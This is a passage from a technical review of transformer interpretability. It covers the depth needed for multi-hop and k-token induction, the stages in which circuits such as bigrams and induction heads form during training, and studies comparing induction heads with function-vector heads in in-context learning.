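Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit for several layers that doesn't depend on a conjecture. Their task prevents the model from using the doubling shortcut. Suppose a text lists which office each manager uses on each day, then who manages whom, and ends by naming an employee and a day. Positions in the office list can't compute their part of the answer in advance, because the day comes last and earlier positions can't read later ones. With L steps of this kind, a small L-layer model fails, while L + 1 layers succeed with a size that grows only as a power of log n. If every position could read every other, a number of layers proportional to log L would be enough.

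The proof rules out L-layer models in which the product of the number of heads, the dimension and the precision is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is the number of tokens in the text. For two layers and a million tokens, that threshold is about 1.06, which any real model exceeds. The result describes how requirements grow as texts become very long and sets no practical limit on today's models.

### Matching the last k tokens

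Extra layers can also help a model match more of the preceding text before it copies. A kth-order induction head attends most to positions where the preceding k tokens are the same as the last k tokens of the text. If several positions match, averaging over them gives the fraction of matches that each token followed.

Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, describe two ways to do this with attention alone. In a two-layer model, k heads in the first layer can each look back a different distance, and the second layer compares the results. With one head per layer, each layer can instead double the stretch of text that a position has information about, from one token to two, then four, and so on. Collecting the current token and the k before it takes ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ layers, and one more does the matching. (The paper gives ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ as the total, but for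 k = 1 that would mean induction in a single layer.)

Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that attention-only models need roughly this many heads or layers, but only by assuming that attention in every layer before the last depends only on position. Their trained models mostly met this assumption for k = 1 and departed from it somewhat for larger k.

Normalisation and feed-forward layers make a more compact method possible. A single head can summarise several tokens as a weighted sum, with a different weight for each distance. Take k = 2 and a vocabulary of "a" and "b", and give the latest token a weight of 1 and the one before it a weight of 3. The text "a b" then becomes the vector (3, 1), with the total for "a" first. If the model is looking for an earlier "a b", the four possible pairs score as follows:

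| Earlier pair | Vector | Dot product with (3, 1) | After scaling both to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a a | (4, 0) | 12 | 0.95 |
| a b | (3, 1) | 10 | 1.00 |
| b a | (1, 3) | 6 | 0.60 |
| b b | (0, 4) | 4 | 0.32 |

The plain dot product gives "a a" a higher score than the exact match because the vector for "a a" is longer. Layer normalisation can remove the difference in length, after which the exact match scores highest. The margin is small, so the model has to multiply the scores by a large number before the softmax.

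The matching head needs a summary of the last k tokens of the text for its query, and a summary of the k tokens before each earlier position for its keys. Rajaraman and colleagues used a separate layer to compute each summary, which makes three layers with one head each. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces this to two layers for any k by using the feed-forward layer to compute one summary from the other. The attention head in the first layer summarises the k tokens before the current one. The feed-forward layer then adds the current token and subtracts the oldest. Because the oldest token has the largest weight, the feed-forward layer can isolate it with a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero.

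The saving in heads and layers requires higher numerical precision. The weights grow as powers of 3, and the number of bits each parameter needs grows with k and with the logarithm of the text's length.

Trained models seem to use similar summaries. Rajaraman and colleagues found that models with one head per layer learned to match up to four tokens with two layers and eight with three, the most they tried. In a two-layer model trained to match three tokens, *What One Cannot, Two Can* shows a first-layer head whose attention rises over the three preceding positions and then drops to zero, as the construction requires. But its proof that gradient descent finds an induction head covers only matching one token (k = 1), in a simplified model where most components are already set correctly.

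### Possible to build, hard to learn

Researchers usually prove that a transformer can do a task by choosing its weights by hand. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects standard techniques for this, with induction heads as one example. Training may not find such weights. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers separately on one, two and three hops. The models learned one hop, and in a further experiment some models trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 still succeeded at size 256. With two or three hops, models failed both tests, although four layers are enough for four hops. Across 19 tasks and seven theories of what transformers can do, predictions that a task was hard were much more accurate than predictions that it was easy.

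Sanford and colleagues' models may have succeeded at up to 16 hops because they were also trained on shorter chains. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in a related task in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. The model has to alternate between k links given in the prompt and k links it must learn from training. In one of their examples, the prompt contains the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, the model also needs to have learned that a quarterback plays football.

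A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can do this task. But if every training example has the full k steps, the number of examples or computations needed to learn it grows exponentially with k. This holds for any method that learns only from approximate averages over the data, a class that serves as a standard stand-in for gradient descent. A model that has learned only some of the hidden links does little better than guessing, so training has no gradual improvement to follow.

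Shorter chains remove this obstacle. Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent can learn the task from a number of examples that grows only as a power of k and of the number of items, if training starts with one-step chains and doubles their length at each stage. Each stage teaches one more layer to combine the jumps that the previous layer learned. Mixing all these lengths from the start also works. The layers still learn in order, because a layer receives almost no training signal until the previous one produces something useful.

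The proof fixes in advance what each head copies, so training only sets where the heads attend and how the answer is read out. Wang and colleagues also trained a standard transformer with feed-forward layers and normalisation, fixing nothing in advance. It learned the four-step task when trained on 100,000 examples with one, two or four steps, but not when trained only on four-step examples.

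## The order in which circuits form during training

A deep transformer has all its layers from the first step of training, but its circuits take time to form. If simpler circuits form first, one training run might pass through the same stages as a series of models with more and more layers: bigrams, then skip-trigrams, then induction. Experiments broadly support this order, but the stages overlap, and some circuits form only with certain kinds of training data.

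### From single words to longer sequences

One way to follow training is to compare a model's predictions at successive checkpoints with predictions from n-gram statistics, which count sequences of n adjacent words or tokens. A unigram prediction uses only overall frequency, a bigram prediction uses the preceding token, and a 5-gram prediction uses the four preceding tokens.

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained two transformers and two LSTMs, an older recurrent design. All four models first moved towards unigram predictions, then towards bigram predictions, and then away from both. Learning word frequencies at first raised the loss on rare words such as "lollipop", because an untrained model gives every token about the same probability, which is higher than a rare word's overall frequency.

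In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested how general this pattern is. They examined 1,418 checkpoints, including those of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and of GPT-2 models trained on a different dataset. They also trained small Pythia transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models on the same texts in the same order. Mamba and RWKV carry information forward in a running state instead of using standard attention heads.

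The researchers tested each checkpoint on about 78,000 words in sentences that did not occur in any model's training data. They correlated the model's log-probabilities for these words with those from n-grams of one to five words. In every model, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, and the peaks for longer n-grams followed in order of length. The predictions of larger models later moved further away from those of the short n-grams. From step 80 onwards, the small models of all three designs correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher.

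These statistics overlap, because a word that is common overall also tends to be common after a particular phrase. To separate them, Michaelov and colleagues used a regression to predict each model's log-probabilities from word frequency, 5-gram probability and how close a word's meaning is to that of its context. The weight on frequency rose sharply, then fell as the weight on 5-grams rose, and finally both levelled off. Together, the three quantities explained 86–98% of the variance at the peak of the frequency phase and at least half at the end of training, even in the largest models. The weight on frequency did not fall all the way to zero, so the models continued to overrate common words relative to 5-gram statistics.

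The timing of the phases was less consistent than their order. Larger Pythia models generally went through them earlier than smaller ones, but the larger GPT-2 model went through them later than the smaller one.

Mamba and RWKV have no standard attention heads but go through the same phases as transformers, so the order probably comes from the task of predicting text, as Michaelov and colleagues suggest. The phases are therefore limited evidence of which circuits a model uses. For example, a transformer whose predictions match trigram frequencies might be using skip-trigrams, a previous-token head or something else.

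### Five stages in a two-layer model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked both predictions and attention heads in a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters. They divided its training into five stages:

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions approach bigram statistics |
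| 900–6,500 | The model learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads become induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Around step 900, the model's cross-entropy against the bigram frequencies was 0.3 nats above its minimum, the entropy of those frequencies. Until then, deleting the position vectors had little effect on the loss, as one would expect of a model that uses only the current token. In the second stage, deleting them raised the loss by a growing amount.

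The heads that later formed the induction circuit also began to compose in the second stage, as measured from their weights, but neither the attention patterns nor the outputs showed induction yet. In-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve later predictions, improved in the fourth stage.

The bigram stage corresponds to a model with no attention layers, and the induction stage to a model with two. The stage between them matches a one-layer model less closely, because skip-trigrams allow any gap between the first two tokens, while Hoogland and colleagues tested sequences of adjacent tokens. Their model could have learned these sequences through skip-trigrams with a fixed gap or through early previous-token heads.

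Training runs with other random seeds went through similar stages, but the researchers don't claim that this holds for other architectures or datasets. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that the induction circuit in a small language model formed between roughly steps 9,000 and 17,500. The circuit, as the paper defines it, includes a first-layer head that attends to the current token. Such heads also mattered in Redwood Research's tests of the simple description of induction.

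### Finding the boundaries between stages

Hoogland and colleagues set these boundaries using the local learning coefficient, λ, without looking at bigrams or induction. λ measures how freely a model's weights can change without raising the loss. A model is more degenerate if more of these changes leave the loss unchanged.

Take a model with two weights, x and y, whose loss exceeds its minimum by x² + y². The weight settings whose excess loss is below ε form a disc with an area proportional to ε. If the excess is only x², y can take any value in the region considered, and the settings form a strip with an area proportional to the square root of ε. The coefficient λ is the power of ε in the area, so it is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip. A lower λ means more degeneracy and, in this sense, a simpler model.

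A real network has too many weights for anyone to measure this volume directly, so Hoogland and colleagues sampled random variations of the weights, favouring those with low loss, and estimated λ from the average rise in loss. They placed a boundary wherever λ briefly stopped rising or falling.

The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. After n data points, the most probable solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

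n · loss + λ ln n.

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a λ that is 10 higher. The simple solution is more probable until n reaches about 9,100, after which the complex one soon becomes much more probable. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, so this is only an analogy for training. It also covers only transitions in which λ rises, but λ fell in the third stage, as the previous-token heads formed. Hoogland and colleagues have no full explanation for that fall.

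### Counting tokens within a prompt

Because ordinary text contains many patterns at once, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues used Markov chains instead in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024). A Markov chain is a random process in which the next token depends only on the current one. They generated each training sequence from a new chain with random transition probabilities, usually over two or three tokens, so the model had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

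Suppose the sequence is "1 2 2 1 2 1 1 2 1". Five of the nine tokens are "1", so a count of single tokens gives "1" a probability of 0.56 of coming next. But the current token is "1", which earlier in the sequence was followed by "2" three times and by "1" once. The best estimate adds one to each of these counts, because all transition probabilities were equally likely in advance. This gives "1" a probability of 2/6, or 0.33.

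A two-layer model can closely approximate this estimate with what Edelman and colleagues call a statistical induction head. The head attends equally to every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so its output reflects how often each token came next.

Two-layer attention-only models began with uniform predictions and soon learned to use single-token counts. After a long plateau, their loss dropped quickly again as they switched to counts of token pairs. By the end of training, their attention patterns matched the induction circuit. A one-layer model's loss never made this second drop. One layer can count single tokens by attending equally to all of them, so the stages match the number of layers in this case. When the next token depended on the previous two, models with three heads per layer went through a further stage.

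The Markov models' phases differ from the n-gram phases of language models. Michaelov and colleagues compared language models' predictions with frequencies in the training data, whereas the Markov models count tokens within each prompt, so even their pair stage is a form of induction.

Edelman and colleagues also tested whether the single-token stage helps. They trained models on chains in which all tokens are equally common in the long run, so single-token counts carry no information. These models had no long plateau and learned faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. The single-token stage was therefore unnecessary, and it seems to have delayed the better solution.

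### Why training stalls on simpler solutions

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) traces these plateaus to the shape of the loss. It proves that the simpler solutions are near-stationary points, where the gradient is almost zero, so each training step changes the model little.

Suppose the next token depends on the last two tokens, but the model uses only the last one. The token "c" follows "a b" with probability 0.9 and "b b" with probability 0.1. If both pairs are equally common, the best prediction from "b" alone is 0.5, which is 0.4 too low after "a b" and 0.4 too high after "b b". A weight that responds only to "b" therefore receives opposite corrections, which cancel.

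A head that attends two tokens back could distinguish the cases. But in this solution, that head writes nothing, and the second layer does not read the part of the residual stream where it would write. Changing only one of these has no effect on the loss, so neither receives a gradient.

The proof covers n-grams of any length and vocabularies of any size, but it assumes a simplified two-layer transformer whose first layer attends only by position. The gradient vanishes completely only when the sequences are infinitely long and the attention weights infinitely large.

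In an experiment with sequences of 32 tokens, where each token depended on the two before it, both first-layer heads at first attended equally to all earlier tokens. During a later plateau in the loss, both attended to the previous token. One then switched to attending to the token two back, and the loss fell again.

The theorem explains why training slows down at these solutions, but not how it moves on from them or why it reaches them in this order. Under certain assumptions, a model that matches only the token two back is also near-stationary, so near-stationarity doesn't favour the ordinary bigram solution.

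### What the first training steps learn

At the start of training, the weights are small enough that researchers can approximate their growth with algebra. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, whose predicted weights closely matched those of a trained three-layer model, keeps only the largest term in each gradient. After s steps with learning rate η, the weights have grown roughly in proportion to these quantities:

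- output matrix: sη
- value matrices: (sη)²
- attention matrices (the QK circuits): (sη)⁴

Doubling the number of training steps doubles the output weights, but multiplies the value weights by 4 and the attention weights by 16. The output matrix can learn from the current token immediately, and its leading term is a table of bigram statistics. The value matrices receive a useful signal only once the output matrix has learned something. The attention matrices receive one only after both have learned something, because where a head attends makes no difference until it writes something useful.

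The value and attention weights also depend on other statistics of the text. One is which tokens occur earlier in the same passage, which links pairs such as "fish" and "pond". Another is which tokens tend to follow the same words and so may be interchangeable, such as "happy" and "sad". These broad associations start to form while bigrams still dominate the model's predictions.

The theory covers only a limited number of early training steps and assumes small initial weights, no feed-forward layers, a separate dimension for every token in the vocabulary, and each update computed from the whole dataset. Pythia-1.4B doesn't meet these conditions, but its token associations still agreed strongly with the theory early in training, except for attention in the first layer. This agreement then weakened, starting in the earlier layers. The theory gives every layer the same leading terms, so it can't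 explain how layers come to do different jobs.

### Which half of the induction circuit comes first

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, applied a similar analysis to the induction circuit itself. Their model reads N items, each followed by a label, then one of the items again, and has to output that item's label.

They proved that 19 numbers describe all the weights throughout training, whatever the size of the model. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, that each update averages over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction in the embedding space. In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large:

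- α, how strongly each label attends to the item before it in the first layer
- β, how strongly the final item matches the copies that the first layer made
- γ, how strongly the model outputs the label that the second layer retrieves

When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the circuit formed in much the same way, slightly faster.

The three always emerge in the order γ, β, α. Before training, the second layer attends equally to everything, so it retrieves an average that includes a little of the right label. Outputting this average is better than outputting nothing, so γ grows first. The untrained first layer also averages over everything before each label. That average includes a little of the label's own item, and β learns to match it. α receives a strong signal only after this, because a clearer copy now directly improves the match.

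The time until γ emerges grows in proportion to N, and the time until the whole circuit is in place grows in proportion to N². Longer lists dilute both the average and the trace. These results also require that only the three numbers change, that training takes infinitely small steps, that all input vectors are at right angles to each other, and that the question is always about the last item on the list.

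In Hoogland and colleagues' model, by contrast, previous-token heads appeared before induction heads. The two results may be compatible, because Muşat and colleagues tracked weights, while Hoogland and colleagues used attention patterns to determine when the heads appeared. Even if an induction head's own weights are well developed, it can't attend to the right place until an earlier head has marked it. In ordinary text, a previous-token head also helps predict common three-token sequences, so it is useful before induction begins.

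Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied how both halves get started on Markov chains. They simplified a two-layer attention-only model until two numbers dominated its learning: the first layer's attention to the previous token, and the strength of matching in the second layer. Each helps mainly when the other is present, which suggests that neither should grow from zero. In sequences of finite length, however, each has a slight advantage of its own:

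- The next token is slightly more likely than usual to be the same as the one before the current token, so attending to the previous token helps a little.
- A token that often follows the current one tends to have slightly more copies of the current token before it, so even an untrained first layer gives the second layer something to match.

Both numbers therefore grow slowly during the plateau. Once they are large enough for softmax to concentrate the attention, the loss drops suddenly. To test this account, Gibson and colleagues replaced the second-to-last token in each sequence with a random one, which removed the first advantage. As the theory predicted, attention to the previous token then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly.

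The first advantage acts mainly through a direct path from the first layer to the output that the finished induction circuit doesn't use. A simpler path can therefore help a later circuit form, even if the single-token solution as a whole delays it.

In this model, the time until induction appears grows only as N/log N, where N is the sequence length. The difference from Muşat and colleagues' N² may come from the tasks, since pairs of tokens recur many times in a Markov chain, while each label in the list appears only once. The N/log N rule held for plain gradient descent but not for more sophisticated training methods.

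### Circuits that overlap, compete or share parts

A model can start one stage before finishing the previous one. In Michaelov and colleagues' models, similarity in meaning already affected predictions within the first 10 to 100 steps, while word frequency was still gaining influence. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports that, before step 100, models distinguish verbs that take an object from those that don't. They distinguish finer classes of verbs later and handle relative clauses only after step 1,000. So some grammar may appear during the n-gram phases, although step counts from different models aren't directly comparable. Older circuits also remain, as the bigram subnetworks in fully trained models show.

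Transformers don't always form an induction circuit after learning to use single-token counts. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with feed-forward layers on a fixed set of Markov chains. A model can memorise the chains' transition probabilities, work out which chain produced a sequence, and use that chain's probabilities to predict the next token. With fewer than about 94 chains, the models went from counting tokens to memorising the chains. With more, they formed an induction circuit.

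Which of the two circuits formed first depended on how quickly each was learned. Near the threshold, runs that differed only in their random starting weights developed one circuit or the other, with few intermediate cases. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Giving a later layer the identity of the chain in use, which made memorising faster, raised the threshold about tenfold. With between 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains, induction formed first, but memorisation would replace it if training continued long enough.

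The competing circuits share parts. In its mature form, the memorising circuit also uses first-layer attention to the previous token, but its second layer averages information about pairs over the whole sequence instead of finding matches. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes sharing in the second layer. Induction gave way to a strategy that relies partly on associations stored in the weights, and the new strategy reused the second-layer induction heads with little change. When the researchers replaced the second layer and unembedding at earlier checkpoints with their final versions, behaviour after the initial jump hardly changed, so most of the later development took place in the first layer.

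Which heads form a model's induction circuit can depend on chance. A model with three layers and one head per layer has three pairs of heads that could form the circuit. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found that the initial weights determine which pair the model uses. Two of the possible circuits share a component, and each helps the other form.

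The heads that perform induction can also change role later in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models of about 1 billion parameters through ten checkpoints each. Induction appeared early, but some of the heads responsible later stopped performing it. Some of these became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on a default token at the start of the text. Ablation showed that the model no longer relied on them for induction.

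## How much in-context learning induction heads explain

Induction heads form early in training, at about the time models become much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads carry out most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Part of the dispute that followed comes from the two meanings of "in-context learning".

In the first sense, in-context learning means that a model's predictions improve as it reads further into a text. Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower the loss is on the 500th token than on the 50th, averaged over many texts. Later researchers call this the token-loss difference. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the actual 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the actual 50th.

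In the second, also called few-shot learning, a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. After "hot: cold, big: small, early:", for instance, it should answer "late". Researchers usually measure this as accuracy. A model can have one of these abilities without the other. A novel that keeps repeating its characters' names becomes easier to predict, even though it contains no task. A head that only copies can't supply "late", because the word doesn't occur in the prompt above.

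### A jump early in training

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models with 1 to 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters. After about 2.5 billion tokens of training, the token-loss difference was still below 0.15 nats. By 5 billion it had risen to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared over the same period, and the overall loss briefly fell faster. The one-layer model formed no induction heads, and its token-loss difference never jumped.

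Changes in individual predictions also fit induction. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, models became much better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it came after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

However, the jump in in-context learning and the induction heads could have a common cause. Models may first learn to combine heads from different layers at this point, which would make other mechanisms possible along with induction. The timing is also less precise for the largest models, because Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for each.

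Models of very different sizes have nearly the same in-context learning score, about 0.4 nats, but this doesn't show that they use the same mechanism. Large models predict better at every position and gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. A large model therefore already has a lower loss at token 50, and reducing it by another 0.4 nats is probably harder and may take additional mechanisms.

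### One layer with smeared keys

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction would need only one layer. They gave each head a trainable number α and replaced its key at position j with a mixture:

new k_j = σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_(j−1).

Here σ is the sigmoid function. In the sequence "7 3 9 7", when σ(α) is near 0, the position of "3" takes its key from the "7" before it but still takes its value from "3". The final "7" can then match that position without a previous-token head.

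One-layer models with these smeared keys made the jump, and two-layer models made it earlier than usual. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction is the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. The experiment is weaker evidence about large models, which have enough heads and layers to use other mechanisms as well.

### Removing heads from small models

The most direct evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations, in which Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads from small models at many points in training. In attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference depended on induction heads, from the start of the jump to the end of training.

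Ablations are harder to interpret in models with feed-forward layers. Those layers can process a head's output, so the effect of removing the head doesn't show how much the head contributed on its own. In one six-layer model, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the score, which the researchers couldn't explain. They had no ablations for their full-scale models.

They graded their own evidence accordingly:

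| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

All these grades refer to the token-loss difference. The smaller study of specific tasks below was meant only to make a broader role plausible.

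### Matching by meaning instead of by token

In their 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that copied exact sequences of random tokens, as their definition of an induction head requires, and also did something more abstract. One was a translation head which, partway through a German sentence, attended to the word in the English or French version whose meaning came next. Its prefix-matching score on random tokens was 0.85, but its copying score was only 0.20. It didn't always raise the logit of the correct translation directly, and the researchers guessed that later layers had to process its output.

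Another head matched categories. The prompt had lines such as "June grape: 1", "blue pear: 3", "July bird: 0" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head had to attend to earlier lines of the same kind. On a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on correct positions. Spreading its attention evenly over four equally common categories would have put about 25% there.

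Such heads could use the ordinary induction circuit on richer inputs. If earlier layers have marked "June grape" as a month and a fruit, a later head can match those properties instead of the tokens. Olsson and colleagues couldn't trace this in the weights. They took the few heads they chose only as evidence that induction could support more general learning.

### Few-shot tasks in larger models

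In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested few-shot accuracy directly in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% (about ten of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B) or 3% with averages. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers.

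In one task, the model had to label a string of letters "Foo" if it alternated, like "X H X H", and "Bar" if it was random. In another, "Foo" stood for a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" for a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The examples never contained the same word pair as the question, so copying an exact match wasn't enough. These are the accuracies with ten examples, where guessing gives 50%:

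| Model and task | Full model | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

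Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples in the prompt improved accuracy on ordinary language tasks, compared with no examples. When Llama-3-8B had to judge whether a sentence was subjective, removing the top 1% of heads cut this benefit by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. In sentiment classification, removing the top heads cut the benefit by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. But in hate-speech detection, removing the top heads did no more damage than removing random ones.

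They also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. In Llama-3-8B, blocking this attention in the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy on the letter task to 65.3%, nearly as far as removing the heads did. In InternLM2-20B, blocking usually did more damage than removal.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models similarly depend on induction heads to predict synthetic token sequences. Without these heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance.

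In all of Crosbie and Shutova's letter and word tasks, the correct label appeared in the prompt, so an induction head could help by copying it. Tasks such as naming opposites require something other than copying.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry information about which task the examples show. They first recorded each head's output at the last token of many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and averaged it. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small", and ran the model again with the head's output replaced by the recorded average. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer y:

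score(h) = P(y | shuffled prompt, output of h replaced) − P(y | shuffled prompt),

averaged over prompts and tasks. A high score means that the head's average output for a task can partly make up for useless examples.

In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, they selected the ten heads with the highest scores. The function vector for a task t is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

v_t = sum over the selected heads h of ā_h,t.

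Adding this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers, makes the model perform the task without useful examples. Todd and colleagues tested this on six tasks, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly when given ten proper examples:

| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
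| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After the researchers added the vector for opposites, GPT-J completed 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with the opposite of x in 67.7% of cases, up from 0.3%.

The effect is strong in early and middle layers but drops sharply in late ones. The vector therefore specifies the task rather than simply pushing the output towards an answer. Later layers still have to find the opposite of the particular word.

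Function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would. But some of them don't show the induction pattern on other texts with repeated tokens, so the two groups overlap only partly.

### Different heads for different measures

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. However, function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on function-vector score.

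This correlation can confound an ablation study, because removing the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations, keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to select the heads.

Without exclusions, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. With exclusions, in models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. Removing induction heads and removing function-vector heads had similar effects only in the smallest model.

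By contrast, the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. In models below 160 million parameters, neither kind mattered much more than random heads, which is hard to reconcile with Olsson and colleagues' results for small models.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Their score measures how much a head improves answers to few-shot prompts, which is the same ability the accuracy test measures, even if the tasks differ. The induction score measures only attention on random tokens. The exclusions also don't settle how to credit a head that acts as both an induction head and a function-vector head. Still, these choices can't easily explain why the ranking reverses when the measure changes.

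Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier ablations credited induction heads with effects that came from heads of both kinds. This may apply to Crosbie and Shutova's results, because they didn't exclude any heads. Their blocking experiment doesn't settle the question, because in the letter task they blocked attention to labels, colons and line breaks, and function-vector heads also get much of their information from the labels. The two studies also used different tasks, and copying is more useful for choosing between "Foo" and "Bar" than for producing a word that the prompt doesn't contain.

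### Heads that start with induction

Yin and Steinhardt found that the Pythia models had strong induction heads by about training step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads emerged around step 16,000 and grew stronger until the end of training. Many of these heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

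Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. The first is that learning to find and copy matching tokens helps heads learn to represent the task, which works better and replaces induction. This fits the evidence that induction appears earlier in training and that heads change from induction to function-vector heads but not the reverse. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The second explanation is that function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores fall because they no longer perform only induction. If so, removing the function-vector heads without strong induction should do less harm to few-shot performance, but removing them seriously damaged it.

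Few-shot accuracy started to rise when induction heads appeared, long before strong function-vector heads did. This is compatible with induction heads helping function-vector heads form, but it could also mean that copying alone solves some of the tasks. Checkpoints can't show whether function-vector heads would have formed without induction heads.

### Training without an incentive to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, changed the training itself. Their method, Hapax, ignores the loss on any token that a model could predict by continuing an earlier pair. Position j doesn't count if

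(x_(i−1), x_i) = (x_(j−1), x_j) for some earlier position i.

In "7 3 9 7 3", the second "7" counts because "9 7" is new, and the last "3" doesn't because "7 3" has already occurred. The model still reads every token, but it gains nothing from copying a repeated continuation.

The researchers trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with Hapax, which ignored 31.7% of positions. They distinguished extractive tasks, where the answer is in the prompt, from abstractive ones, where the model must produce something new, such as the capital of a country. Because some abstractive tasks have few possible answers, the right one often appears in the examples by chance, so the researchers also ran a version in which no example had the same answer as the question.

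| | Normal training | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens, after 5,000 steps | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, answer excluded from examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Heads whose prefix-matching score ever exceeded 0.8 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |

By the end of training, accuracy on repeating random tokens was 66% lower with Hapax. Hapax also lowered accuracy on all but one of the extractive tasks on which the models differed significantly. The overall score on abstractive tasks hardly changed, and both models began to learn these tasks at about the same time. A model trained to ignore the same number of randomly chosen positions still repeated tokens with 93.5% accuracy, so having fewer positions to learn from doesn't explain the loss of copying.

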